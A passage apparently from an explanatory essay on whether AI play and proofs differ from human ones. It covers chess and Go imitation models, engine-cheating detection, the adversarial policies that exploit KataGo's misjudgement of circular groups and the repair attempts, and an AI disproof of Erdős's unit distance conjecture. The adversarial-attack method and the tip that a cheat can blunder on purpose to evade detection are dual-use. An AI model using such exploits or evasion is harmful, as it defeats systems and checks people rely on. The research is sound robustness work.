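McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared the programs with one another. The strongest Leela agreed with the 1900-level Maia in 63% of positions, but with the deepest-searching Stockfish they tested in only 47%. By this measure, a program that had learned chess from self-play was closer to a model of human players than to another engine. Part of the similarity between Leela and Maia may come from the network design they share. Even so, the result gives some support to the commentators who found AlphaZero's style more human than that of older engines, and it shows that there is no single engine style to contrast with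 human play.

### Predicting human blunders

Human mistakes are also partly predictable. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained a separate network to predict whether a person was about to blunder, and tested it on equal numbers of blunders and other moves, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the position alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings and the time left.

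Predicting which blunder a person will make is harder, because a position usually offers many bad moves. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time, even when the mistake is as bad as giving away the queen. At its low setting, Stockfish occasionally chooses an inferior move, often one that doesn't resemble the errors people make. This is probably why the players in the blind test used words such as "strange" and "weird" most often when facing it.

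Maia is an imperfect stand-in for people, especially in positions that people rarely reach. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) had Maia and Leela play as a team against Stockfish, choosing randomly between their suggestions at each move, and then checked Maia's suggestions for known human biases. Maia showed most of them, but it showed no more of the human reluctance to move pieces backwards than Leela did. Such gaps are a problem for the third step of the procedure, because a machine's games may contain many positions unlike any the human model learned from.

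### Human-imitation models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models predict human moves better. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several on the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

| Model | Year | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 2025 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

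GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, matched 53.7% of moves, more than Maia-2. One likely reason is that it had the earlier moves of the game, whereas Maia-2 had only the current position. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3's design became substantially more accurate when it also received the seven previous positions, but that adding earlier ones did not help. *Otter* (2026) also supports this explanation. Its model matches 55.23% of moves using the clock times and the history of the game, while a version with only the position matches 47.61%. Otter was tested on different games, so its score can't be compared directly with Maia-3's.

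Knowing who is playing can also help predict moves, though estimates of how much vary. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) adapted Maia-2 to individual players and gained only 0.5% in accuracy. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) describes an earlier project that gained 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 games from each player. Even if the gain is small, players may have their own styles, since two players can choose the same move most of the time and still differ recognizably in the rest.

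### Strong people play engine moves

Maia-3 is less reliable for the best players. Its training puts everyone rated above 2600 into one group, so it has little basis for distinguishing a player rated 2700 from one rated 3200. Carlson added a second stage. After Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network uses the output of both programs to predict the player's move. For Lichess players rated above 3000, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves in fast games from 60.1% to 66.1%. It made little difference for players rated below 2800.

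The engine's evaluations produced most of the gain. A version trained on the same games without them was only about half a percent better than Maia-3 on a surprisal-based measure. The evaluations helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. Strong players calculate, so they often choose moves that an engine also rates highly. A model that leaves out calculation underestimates the probability of those moves, which makes the players look more like machines than they are.

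Top players might also have memorized engine moves, or some might have been cheating undetected. Carlson answers the first possibility well by repeating the experiment in Go with KataGo's human-imitation network, which predicts how a player of a given rank or era would move. Professionals in 2014 and 2015 had no superhuman engine to learn from, yet adding search improved predictions of their moves by 1.8%, again by the surprisal-based measure. The improvement for professional games from 2025 was 2.2%, and the difference is too small to be statistically meaningful. For amateurs, search made almost no difference to the predictions.

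Cheating is harder to rule out, and it can badly distort a baseline. In Carlson's raw samples of players rated above 3000, automated accounts and players whom Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules supplied between 76% and 98% of the moves. Carlson removed these accounts, but a researcher who kept them would have compared machines mostly with other machines. There were no automated accounts among club players.

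### Local patterns in Go

Coquidé, Georgeot and Giraud (2017), in *Distinguishing humans from computers in the game of go*, used local patterns of stones instead of move predictions. They recorded only the eight points around each new stone, each of which can be empty, black or white. There are 1,107 such patterns, allowing for the edges of the board and counting rotations, reflections and colour swaps as the same. They turned a collection of games into a network by linking two patterns whenever a move in one led to a nearby move in the other.

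They then ranked the patterns with PageRank, a method known from web search. It imagines a walker who moves at random along the links, and it ranks each pattern by how much time the walker spends there. To compare two collections, they calculated the typical difference between a pattern's two ranks:

σ = √(average of (rank in A − rank in B)²),

taken over the more important half of the patterns. Two random rankings would give about 450.

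The collections were 8,000 games by human amateurs, 8,000 that the program GNU Go played against itself, and 8,000 by a stronger program, Fuego. Comparing one half of the human games with the other gave a σ of 43.66, and doing the same with GNU Go's games gave 24.04. Comparing the human games with GNU Go's gave 192.58, more than four times the value for the two human halves.

This is strong evidence that the two collections differ, but it doesn't show that GNU Go falls outside the range of individual people. Each half of the human collection mixes many players, so their individual differences cancel out. The figure of 43.66 therefore mainly measures chance variation in how the collection was split, rather than differences between individual players. A fair test would compare GNU Go with single players, or with groups of players who share a style. GNU Go is also a weak program, and Coquidé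 and colleagues didn't match the players' strength. Fuego was closer to people, at least in the most important patterns. Its top 20 included 18 of the human top 20, while GNU Go's included 12.

Coquidé and colleagues reported that AlphaGo was also well separated from people, based on 50 games. But small collections give noisier rankings. When they cut the human samples from 4,000 games to 1,000, σ between people rose from 43.66 to 66.71. They had no 50-game human sample to compare with AlphaGo's, so some of AlphaGo's apparent distance from people may come from the size of the collection.

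### Detecting engine help in Go

People who investigate cheating have to answer a closely related question, usually from fewer games. *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) measured the effect of each move by how much it changed KataGo's estimate of the final score. A perfect move has an effect near zero, and a mistake that loses two points has an effect of −2.

In a game between two strong players who were probably not cheating, both averaged about −0.65 points per move. In a game where both players were probably using an engine, the averages were −0.25 and −0.20. In another game, a suspected cheater playing against a professional averaged −0.16 over the first 61 moves.

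That suspect's play then became sloppier. Most Go engines maximize their chance of winning, not their margin, so once that chance reaches about 98%, they give away points that no longer matter. A strong human opponent can often notice the change. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also looked for a nearly constant delay before every move, easy or hard, matching the time needed to copy a position into a program and read off the answer.

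Egri-Nagy and Törmänen had good reason to treat these as clues for a human judge. The average effect depends on the type of game, because a quiet position offers fewer chances to lose points than a complicated fight. Professionals have also adopted engine techniques since 2016, producing what the researchers call a "human-AI blend". A careful cheat can vary the timing and add a few deliberate mistakes. The researchers had no proof of cheating in the games they presented, but in a real online tournament their tools helped identify a player who then confessed.

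Average points lost also mainly measures strength. A test based on it would pass a weak program with a thoroughly inhuman style as human and flag a person who played almost perfectly. KataGo evaluates most positions accurately, despite a known blind spot, but its evaluations measure how good a move is rather than how humanlike it is.

### How chess officials test for engine help

Chess officials use a similar comparison that adjusts for the player's rating. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-known version and has advised FIDE, the international chess federation. His talk *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* describes the underlying data, which include more than a million positions with engine analysis of up to 50 alternative moves each. He uses such data to estimate how often a player of a given rating should choose the engine's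 first move, and how far the player's moves should, on average, fall short of the best ones. The test measures the gap between the expected and actual figures in standard deviations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player is expected to match the engine on 50% of 400 moves but matches it on 60%. If the moves are independent, the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the player is four standard deviations above expectation. An honest player would do that by luck about once in 30,000 tries. This would be strong evidence against a player already suspected for another reason, such as a hidden phone, but if officials screened 100,000 honest players, they could expect about three to score that high.

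Games played before strong engines existed are a useful check on cheat detection, because the players could not have used one. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen cite earlier chess research which found that engine analysis would have classified some of these games as cheating. They doubt that fully automatic detection will ever be feasible.

### Adding up the evidence

The likelihood ratio combines the evidence from a whole game in one number. If the human model gives a move probability h and a model of engine play gives it probability e, the move contributes log₂(e / h) bits, which is its surprisal under the human model minus its surprisal under the engine model. This contribution is positive if the move is more typical of the engine and negative if it is more typical of a person.

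Suppose the geometric means of h and e are 0.40 and 0.55 (the geometric mean is the right average because the probabilities multiply). One move then contributes an average of log₂(0.55 / 0.40), or 0.46 bits, which is very little evidence. Fifty moves contribute 23 bits, so the game is about 8 million (2<sup>23</sup>) times more probable under the engine model than under the human model.

Easy positions add nothing to that total. When one player captures a piece and the other has to recapture, both models may give the reply a probability of 0.99, so the move adds log₂(0.99 / 0.99) = 0 bits. If 20 of the 50 moves were like this and the other 30 had the typical values above, the evidence would be 14 bits, or about 14,000 to 1. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that both Maia and Leela matched people more often in positions with only one good move, so a high match rate may mean only that the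 game was simple.

Moves within a game also depend on one another. Multiplying their probabilities is valid if each probability accounts for all earlier moves, but a model that uses only the current position counts a single decision several times. A player who decides to attack the king may need five moves to do it, and after the first, the others are much less surprising. In the extreme case where 50 moves amount to ten independent decisions, the evidence shrinks to 4.6 bits, or 24 to 1.

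Errors in the models can matter just as much. Carlson reduced the average surprisal of the best blitz players' moves by 18.5% by adding engine evaluations. The same reduction would raise the human model's typical probability from 0.40 to 0.47. The evidence from 50 moves would then be 10.7 bits, so the ratio would fall from 8 million to about 1,700. Every move would still favour the engine, but most of the apparent evidence would have come from a human model that underestimated strong players.

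An overconfident engine model causes the opposite error. If it gives a blunder a probability of 0.0001 and the human model gives it 0.20, that one move contributes −11 bits and cancels about half of the original 23, so a cheat could play such a move on purpose to weaken the evidence.

Even if the ratio is correct, the probability that a player used an engine also depends on how common engine use is. If one player in 1,000 uses an engine, a ratio of 1,700 gives odds of only about 1.7 to 1 that this player did.

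The safest remedy is to calculate the same total for many people of similar strength whose games are known to be their own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that their totals over 50 moves average −8 bits with a standard deviation of 12. A total of 23 bits is 2.6 standard deviations above that mean, and if the totals follow a normal distribution, about one honest player in 200 would score as high. Because this comparison uses the spread measured among real players, it accounts for much of the dependence between moves and many of the models' errors. It works only if the comparison group resembles the player, so someone who has trained with engines for years should be compared with others who have done the same.

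The ratio also compares only the two explanations that go into it. It would favor the human explanation for Maia's games, because Maia plays the moves that are most likely under a model of human play. But Maia chooses each move in a single pass through a network, without looking even one move ahead.

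## Testing with mistakes and unusual positions

Mistakes can distinguish players who look alike when they play well. If a child adds 27 and 35 and gets 62, the answer doesn't show which method the child used, but 52 suggests that the child forgot to carry the one. In a chess position with a single winning move, a grandmaster and an engine will both play it, even if they found it in different ways. The same position may have thirty bad moves, and the game gives a player no reason to choose a particular one, so the choice of error depends more on how that player judges positions. Human errors are also regular enough for the chess model Maia to predict many of them.

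### Measuring whether two players make the same errors

Error consistency is the agreement between two players' errors beyond what chance would produce. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare people with image-recognition networks, and measured it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two players agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If one is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and their errors are unrelated, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

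Suppose two players each solve 90 of 100 positions. By chance, both would be right on 81 and both wrong on 1, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, and they share 5 of their 10 mistakes, compared with the 1 expected by chance. A κ of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same positions.

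Any such score should be judged against how well people agree with one another. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared the decisions of image networks with decisions read from monkeys' brain activity. The average κ was 0.13 between networks and monkeys, but only 0.22 between monkeys.

The same paper found that a low κ can come partly from a difference in accuracy. This is a serious problem when comparing superhuman players with people. Suppose an engine solves 99% of positions and a person solves 80%. Even if the person also fails on every position the engine gets wrong, the two are both right or both wrong on only 81% of positions. Chance agreement is 79.4%, so κ cannot exceed 0.08. When one side is nearly always right, the error rates are more informative than κ.

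Kappa also counts two players as agreeing when they make different mistakes in the same position. A stricter version for games would require both players to make the same wrong move. It is unclear whether anyone has calculated error consistency for Go, chess or mathematics. The closest result in games is Maia's record of predicting people's exact blunders.

### The circular groups that Go programs misjudge

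Researchers found the best-known inhuman error in Go by building a program to look for one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an "adversary" solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but had no access to its weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

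The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on the final count. The team blocked this with a rule against premature passing and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large group of stones that formed a loop and then misjudge it as safe. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

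| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo with 4,096 simulations is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but not reliably. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move and gave it a billion simulations. It still chose a losing move in all five.

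The adversary plays badly. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a novice, and a novice on the team beat it. It therefore wins against KataGo because of KataGo's mistake, not through general skill. Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a normal player of its strength would never win.

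Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won in the same way without a computer's help, beating a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. In normal play, the human needs the extra stones. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He said beforehand that an even game was impossible to win.

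### Why competent people avoid the error

A player can check whether a group is in danger by tracing its stones and counting the empty points next to them. The count works the same way whether the group is a line, a clump or a loop. Wang and colleagues judged that in a typical game KataGo lost, the moves that would have saved its group were trivial for any human at its level, and that someone who had played for only a few months might have found them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put an amateur's chance of defending correctly at "virtually 100%".

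These are expert judgements, not results from a controlled trial. The adversary's low rank on the public server supports them, since its rank would have been higher if people had regularly fallen into its traps. It was at some disadvantage there, because it still chose its moves as if its human opponents would reply like KataGo.

Pairs of nearly identical positions give the strongest evidence of what KataGo gets wrong. Wang and colleagues took positions with a circular group and broke the loop by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones. The same groups lived or died, the best move stayed the same, and the score changed by at most a point. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. The loop itself must be causing the error, because changing one or two stones leaves the position just as complicated.

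David Wu, who created KataGo, gave a partial explanation in an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is permanently safe if it has two "eyes", separate empty points that it surrounds, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Some eyes are false, meaning the opponent can eventually destroy them. Players' rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule fails for some groups that form a loop, where two apparently false eyes keep the group alive. Such groups are very rare in KataGo's training games, so Wu thinks the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups and gets the wrong answer. He adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

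### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began using hand-picked positions with circular groups to start about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of its games against the same version of KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move.

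Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs by training new adversaries against each. The first was Wu's, which had continued in the meantime. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third was a new program, trained with a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information mainly from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that KataGo's might have learned a local test of safety that fails for large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly.

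| Repaired program, with 65,536 simulations per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | 27% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

A different adversary played each version, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. All four adversaries in the table exploited circular groups, but the size of the loop and the stones inside it varied. To people these variations are subtle and no harder to handle. The networks learned to handle the variations they had trained on, but not reliably new ones. Another adversary found an unrelated error, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. This adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move, but did much worse against deeper search.

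With the network design apparently ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never explore positions with circular groups. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found the same weakness in networks that had learned from a million games between strong human players. In 720 games against the original adversary, all started from positions with a circular group, a standard convolutional network lost 70% and one that mixed in transformer layers lost 24%. The improvement suggests that design does matter. However, earlier repairs had failed when a new adversary was trained against them, and Ju and colleagues did not report trying this on the better network.

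Their result also bears on human-imitation models, because the standard network learned only from human moves yet made a mistake that people rarely make. Human games contain few circular groups, so imitating them gives a network little training in how people would judge one. A program can therefore match human moves in ordinary positions but, in unusual ones, make mistakes that the people it imitates would not.

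Work on KataGo's blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. Wu said in the 2026 interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved" because there are too many variations to cover with examples. KataGo itself has since adopted transformers, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It is unclear whether the new networks can still lose to a newly trained adversary, and the 78% in the table is a reason not to assume that changing the design has solved the problem.

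### How to build a test with unusual positions

The Go experiments suggest a procedure that would work for other systems:

1. Choose positions that people find easy and that training rarely covers. Pair each with an ordinary position that is almost identical, so that any difference in the results has one likely cause.
2. Add disguised copies. *TsuGO* (2026), a set of Go problems for language models, rotates and reflects the board and swaps the colours. None of this affects the solution, so a model that changes its answer was probably relying on a memorized layout or on the coordinates.
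3. Give the same positions to a human control group whose level of skill is fixed in advance. Shuffle the order for each person, as *Beyond accuracy* recommends, because otherwise everyone may tire and fail on the same late items, which would look like a shared blind spot.
4. Write down the predictions before anyone sees the results, including how large a difference would count as inhuman.

For the third step, Tseng and colleagues offer a useful standard, calling a system "human-robust" if there is no point in its play where a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could take over and consistently and intentionally do much better. The word "intentionally" excludes habits that help only by luck. Beginners often make unnecessary defensive moves, and occasionally one saves a group they hadn't known was in danger. An early version of KataGo escaped some of the adversary's traps in much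 the same way.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a test has 50 pairs of positions. People solve 96% of the ordinary positions and 92% of the unusual ones, and the largest drop for any one person is 10 percentage points. The researchers have said in advance that they will call a drop of more than 20 points inhuman. A program that falls from 98% to 44% has dropped 54 points, which is far outside the human range. If it falls only to 90%, its 8-point drop is larger than the average person's but smaller than the largest human drop.

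Researchers should also test on new positions, built with the same feature as those the adversary found but without consulting the program they are testing. Training an adversary is a search for failures, so reusing the positions it found would only confirm that the search had worked.

In mathematics, the test would need wrong proofs, such as AI systems' failed attempts at Euclid's theorems, because a formal proof that Lean has accepted contains no errors to compare.

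### Human blind spots

People have blind spots too. Training the adversary that beat KataGo took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one high-end graphics processor, and no one has searched nearly as hard for the positions in which a particular grandmaster goes wrong. A fair test would therefore also include positions known to fool people, to see whether they fool the program.

Looped groups are one candidate for such a test. Wu says that they can trick people at first, and that players sometimes ask why such a group isn't dead. But in his experience, a person usually understands the idea after a few examples, while a network needs a great many and still fails on some new variations. The failed repairs support his claim about networks. His claim about people is plausible but rests on observation. It would be easy to test by showing novices a few worked examples and then new variations.

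It also matters whether KataGo has one odd flaw or many. A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the human concepts, with a bug or two that further training could remove, or it may have a vast number of misjudgements that new adversaries will keep finding. Most of the successful attacks so far involve circular groups, which supports the first possibility. But the premature passes and the two-stone gift were different errors, and the weakness with circular groups has persisted despite several years of repairs, so "a bug or two" looks too optimistic.

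Neither possibility makes KataGo's normal play alien. Circular groups seldom occur in ordinary games, so the error hardly affects whether people can predict or follow the rest of its moves. It does weaken the common inference that if KataGo's assessments match people's in ordinary positions, it must reach them in the same way. KataGo's assessment of which groups are safe will nearly always match a competent amateur's, but closing a loop with a single stone can change KataGo's assessment when it shouldn't change the amateur's.

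## Judging whether people would have had a proof's ideas

A newly solved problem has no earlier human proof to set beside the machine's, so mathematicians who want to know whether an AI proof is alien read it and ask whether a person would have had the same ideas. They go about it in three steps:

1. Find the key steps, meaning those that a specialist could not fill in as routine.
2. Trace each key step to earlier publications.
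3. For anything left over, ask how small a hint would have led a specialist to it.

A literature search alone can show that people already had a proof's ideas. In autumn 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to heise online's *Creative solution*, the mathematicians Terence Tao and Thomas Bloom pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. Such solutions can be hard to find. Scientific American describes how Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that unknowingly solved another Erdős problem. Someone who had never seen the paper could easily have credited Gemini with the idea.

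### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points.

Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit. In a large grid of whole-number points, most points have 12 others at distance 5: four along the grid lines and eight at the corners of 3-4-5 triangles. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 gives about 6n pairs at distance 1. Most points have 32 others at distance √1105, so shrinking by that factor instead gives about 16n pairs.

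Complex numbers explain where these neighbours come from. Write the grid point (a, b) as a + bi, where i² = −1. Numbers of this form with whole a and b are the Gaussian integers, and the squared distance from zero is a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi). Some ordinary primes split into two factors in this system:

- 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)
- 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)
- 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i)

Since 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, we can choose one factor of each prime and multiply the three chosen factors to get a point at distance √1105. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose, and rotating each result by quarter turns gives four points, for a total of 32.

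Each further prime doubles the number of neighbours, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to grow. The next usable prime is 29, which requires 29 times as many points for one more doubling, and later primes require even larger increases. The grid therefore gives about n<sup>1 + c/log log n</sup> pairs, where c is a constant, and the extra exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The best proved upper limit, from 1984, is n<sup>4/3</sup> up to a constant factor.

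### Number fields of growing degree

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by proving that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n<sup>1+ε</sup> unit distances. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, traces where its ideas came from, and includes a personal assessment from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote it.

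The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions, some extra numbers such as i or √5, and everything that arithmetic can produce from them. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its elements. Adding i gives degree 2, because every element has the form a + bi, where a and b are fractions. Adding √5 as well gives degree 4.

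An ordinary prime can split into more factors in a larger field. In the Gaussian integers, 101 splits into one pair, (10 + i)(10 − i). If we also include √5, it splits into two pairs, and in a suitable field of degree 2f it splits into f pairs. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2<sup>f</sup> combinations from a single prime, whereas Erdős's grid would need f different primes to give as many. Some combinations are lost because the factors are "ideals", which do not always correspond to a number in the field.

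Each element of such a field corresponds to f points in the plane, one for each way of interpreting the extra numbers (√5, for instance, can stand for the positive or the negative root). The proof collects the elements whose f points all lie within a fixed distance of a centre, then plots only one point for each element. It uses fields in which an element at distance 1 from zero under one interpretation is at distance 1 under all of them. Adding such an element to one in the collection therefore moves all f points by exactly 1, so none ends up far outside the region.

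The numbers of points and of neighbours now both grow exponentially with f. For example, if 100<sup>f</sup> points each had 2<sup>f</sup> neighbours at distance 1, there would be 200<sup>f</sup> pairs, apart from a factor of 2. That is the number of points raised to the power log 200 / log 100, or about 1.15, however large f becomes. Doubling the number of neighbours per point always takes 100 times as many points, while in Erdős's grid the factor grows with each doubling.

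This works only if the losses do not grow too fast with the degree. Golod and Shafarevich constructed suitable infinite sequences of fields, called class field towers, in 1964. The shortened proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, a far smaller gain than in the illustration.

### Which of the ideas were new

Alon and colleagues traced most of the ingredients to earlier work. Mathematicians had thought of using other number fields to try to disprove the conjecture. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had combined prime factors in a similar way in 2007, though they needed to produce only one number this way and the new proof needs many. Lenstra had used class field towers to build error-correcting codes in 1986. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had constructed towers in which infinitely many primes keep splitting at every level, which is more than the new proof needs.

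The new idea was to keep the primes fixed and let the degree of the field grow. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explained why specialists had little reason to try it. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger field and let the distances grow. Sawin calculated that this gives exactly Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks. That result gives no hint that the choice of field matters, so a specialist would probably have stopped there.

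Jacob Tsimerman tried to build a counterexample before the AI proof appeared, using a varying family of fields of limited degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out, and he made no progress. So at least one person had thought of the crucial step and put it aside, much as Go players knew the fifth-line shoulder hit but had a rule against it.

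Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, listed four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to find the proof:

1. Spend significant time on the problem.
2. Try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős often said he believed it.
3. Expect other number fields to be worth a long exploration.
4. Know class field theory well enough to see that existing theorems answer the resulting question about towers.

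Each condition is ordinary, but few people met all four. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that a group with the same expertise as the nine would have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had spent as much time on the problem as the nine later spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Noga Alon stressed that many excellent researchers had tried the problem and failed. The two views are compatible, since most of those researchers worked in combinatorics and were trying to prove the conjecture. Arul Shankar called the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious.

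People quickly simplified the proof. The model had drawn its combinations from t ordinary primes, using each once, and had to balance t against the number ℓ of primes that increase the losses. The losses grow roughly like e<sup>cℓ log ℓ</sup>, but t can grow like ℓ², so 2<sup>t</sup> eventually exceeds them. Sawin saw that a single prime, used many times, is enough. The theorem of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna also removes the need for this balancing, since it allows t to be as large as one likes. The model had built its tower from steps of degree 3, but steps of degree 2 are slightly simpler to write down.

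Sawin then raised the exponent to about 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Sawin's paper is about as long as OpenAI's original, according to Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026). Specialists could analyze and strengthen the proof within days, which suggests that its ideas fitted easily with what they already knew. The detours are weaker evidence, because people's first proofs often contain them too.

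### Measuring a proof by the hint it needs

In his part of the *Remarks*, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who leads a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, described a way to quantify such judgements. His measure, which he called "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", is the length of the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct the proof. It is named after Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure in computer science, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

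An expert can always do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2<sup>k</sup> possible hints. Gowers therefore suggested a difficulty of roughly

2<sup>k</sup> + t,

where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof once the hint is known. A longer hint raises the first term and lowers the second. Suppose an expert needs 10,000 hours with no hint, 300 hours with an 8-bit hint and 10 hours with a 12-bit one. Counting one hour per possible hint, the totals are 10,001, 556 and 4,106, so the difficulty is 556. Gowers acknowledged that the formula leaves out the time it takes to explore the possible hints. A wrong hint can waste months.

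To define the length of a hint, he imagined a book in which the most commonly useful hints have the shortest codes. His sequence for the unit distance problem has three hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded in size.

Gowers had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture, and he thought most experts were as confident in it as he was. If they gave it a 5% chance of being false, the first hint, to look for a disproof, is worth log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. It would be worth only one bit if they had thought a proof and a disproof equally likely. The second hint is generic, so it is worth few bits, and it leads naturally from the Gaussian integers to larger fields. The third came from Sawin, who thought it would help a lot but would probably not turn the rest of the proof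 into an exercise.

Gowers had the impression that the whole sequence is fairly short. He guessed, in what he called wild speculation, that experts would have needed a much longer one to find Guth and Katz's proof on the closely related distinct distances problem. If he is right, the AI's proof was less surprising to specialists than a celebrated human proof, and so is well within the range of what people produce.

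The length of a hint, like the surprisal of a Go move, measures in bits how far something departs from what experts expected. Move 37, for example, had a surprisal of 13.3 bits. The chance of meeting Bloom's conditions can also be expressed in bits. If a mathematician in the field had a 1 in 2 chance of meeting the first condition and, given the earlier ones, a 1 in 10 chance of meeting each of the other three, the chance of meeting all four would be 1 in 2,000, or about 11 bits.

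Those chances are invented, whereas anyone can check a human-imitation model's predictions on new games. Judgments about hints rest only on the opinion of a few readers who have already seen the answer. A mathematician who has the right hint may also still face months of work, while a Go move is complete once it is named. Gowers's measure takes the shortest hint that would lead to the proof, however the proof was found, so a proof that a program reached by a bizarre path could still get a low score.

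### Erdős problem 1196

A month before the unit distance result, a language model solved another Erdős problem using an approach that specialists had missed for decades. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with the primes or {4, 6, 9}. Its Erdős sum is the total of 1/(a log a) over all members a. The primes have the largest possible sum, about 1.64. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if all the members are large, the sum cannot be much more than 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had lowered the upper bound for such sets to about 1.40.

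In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* says the model took about 80 minutes. The model proved that if every member is at least x, the sum is at most 1 plus a constant divided by log x.

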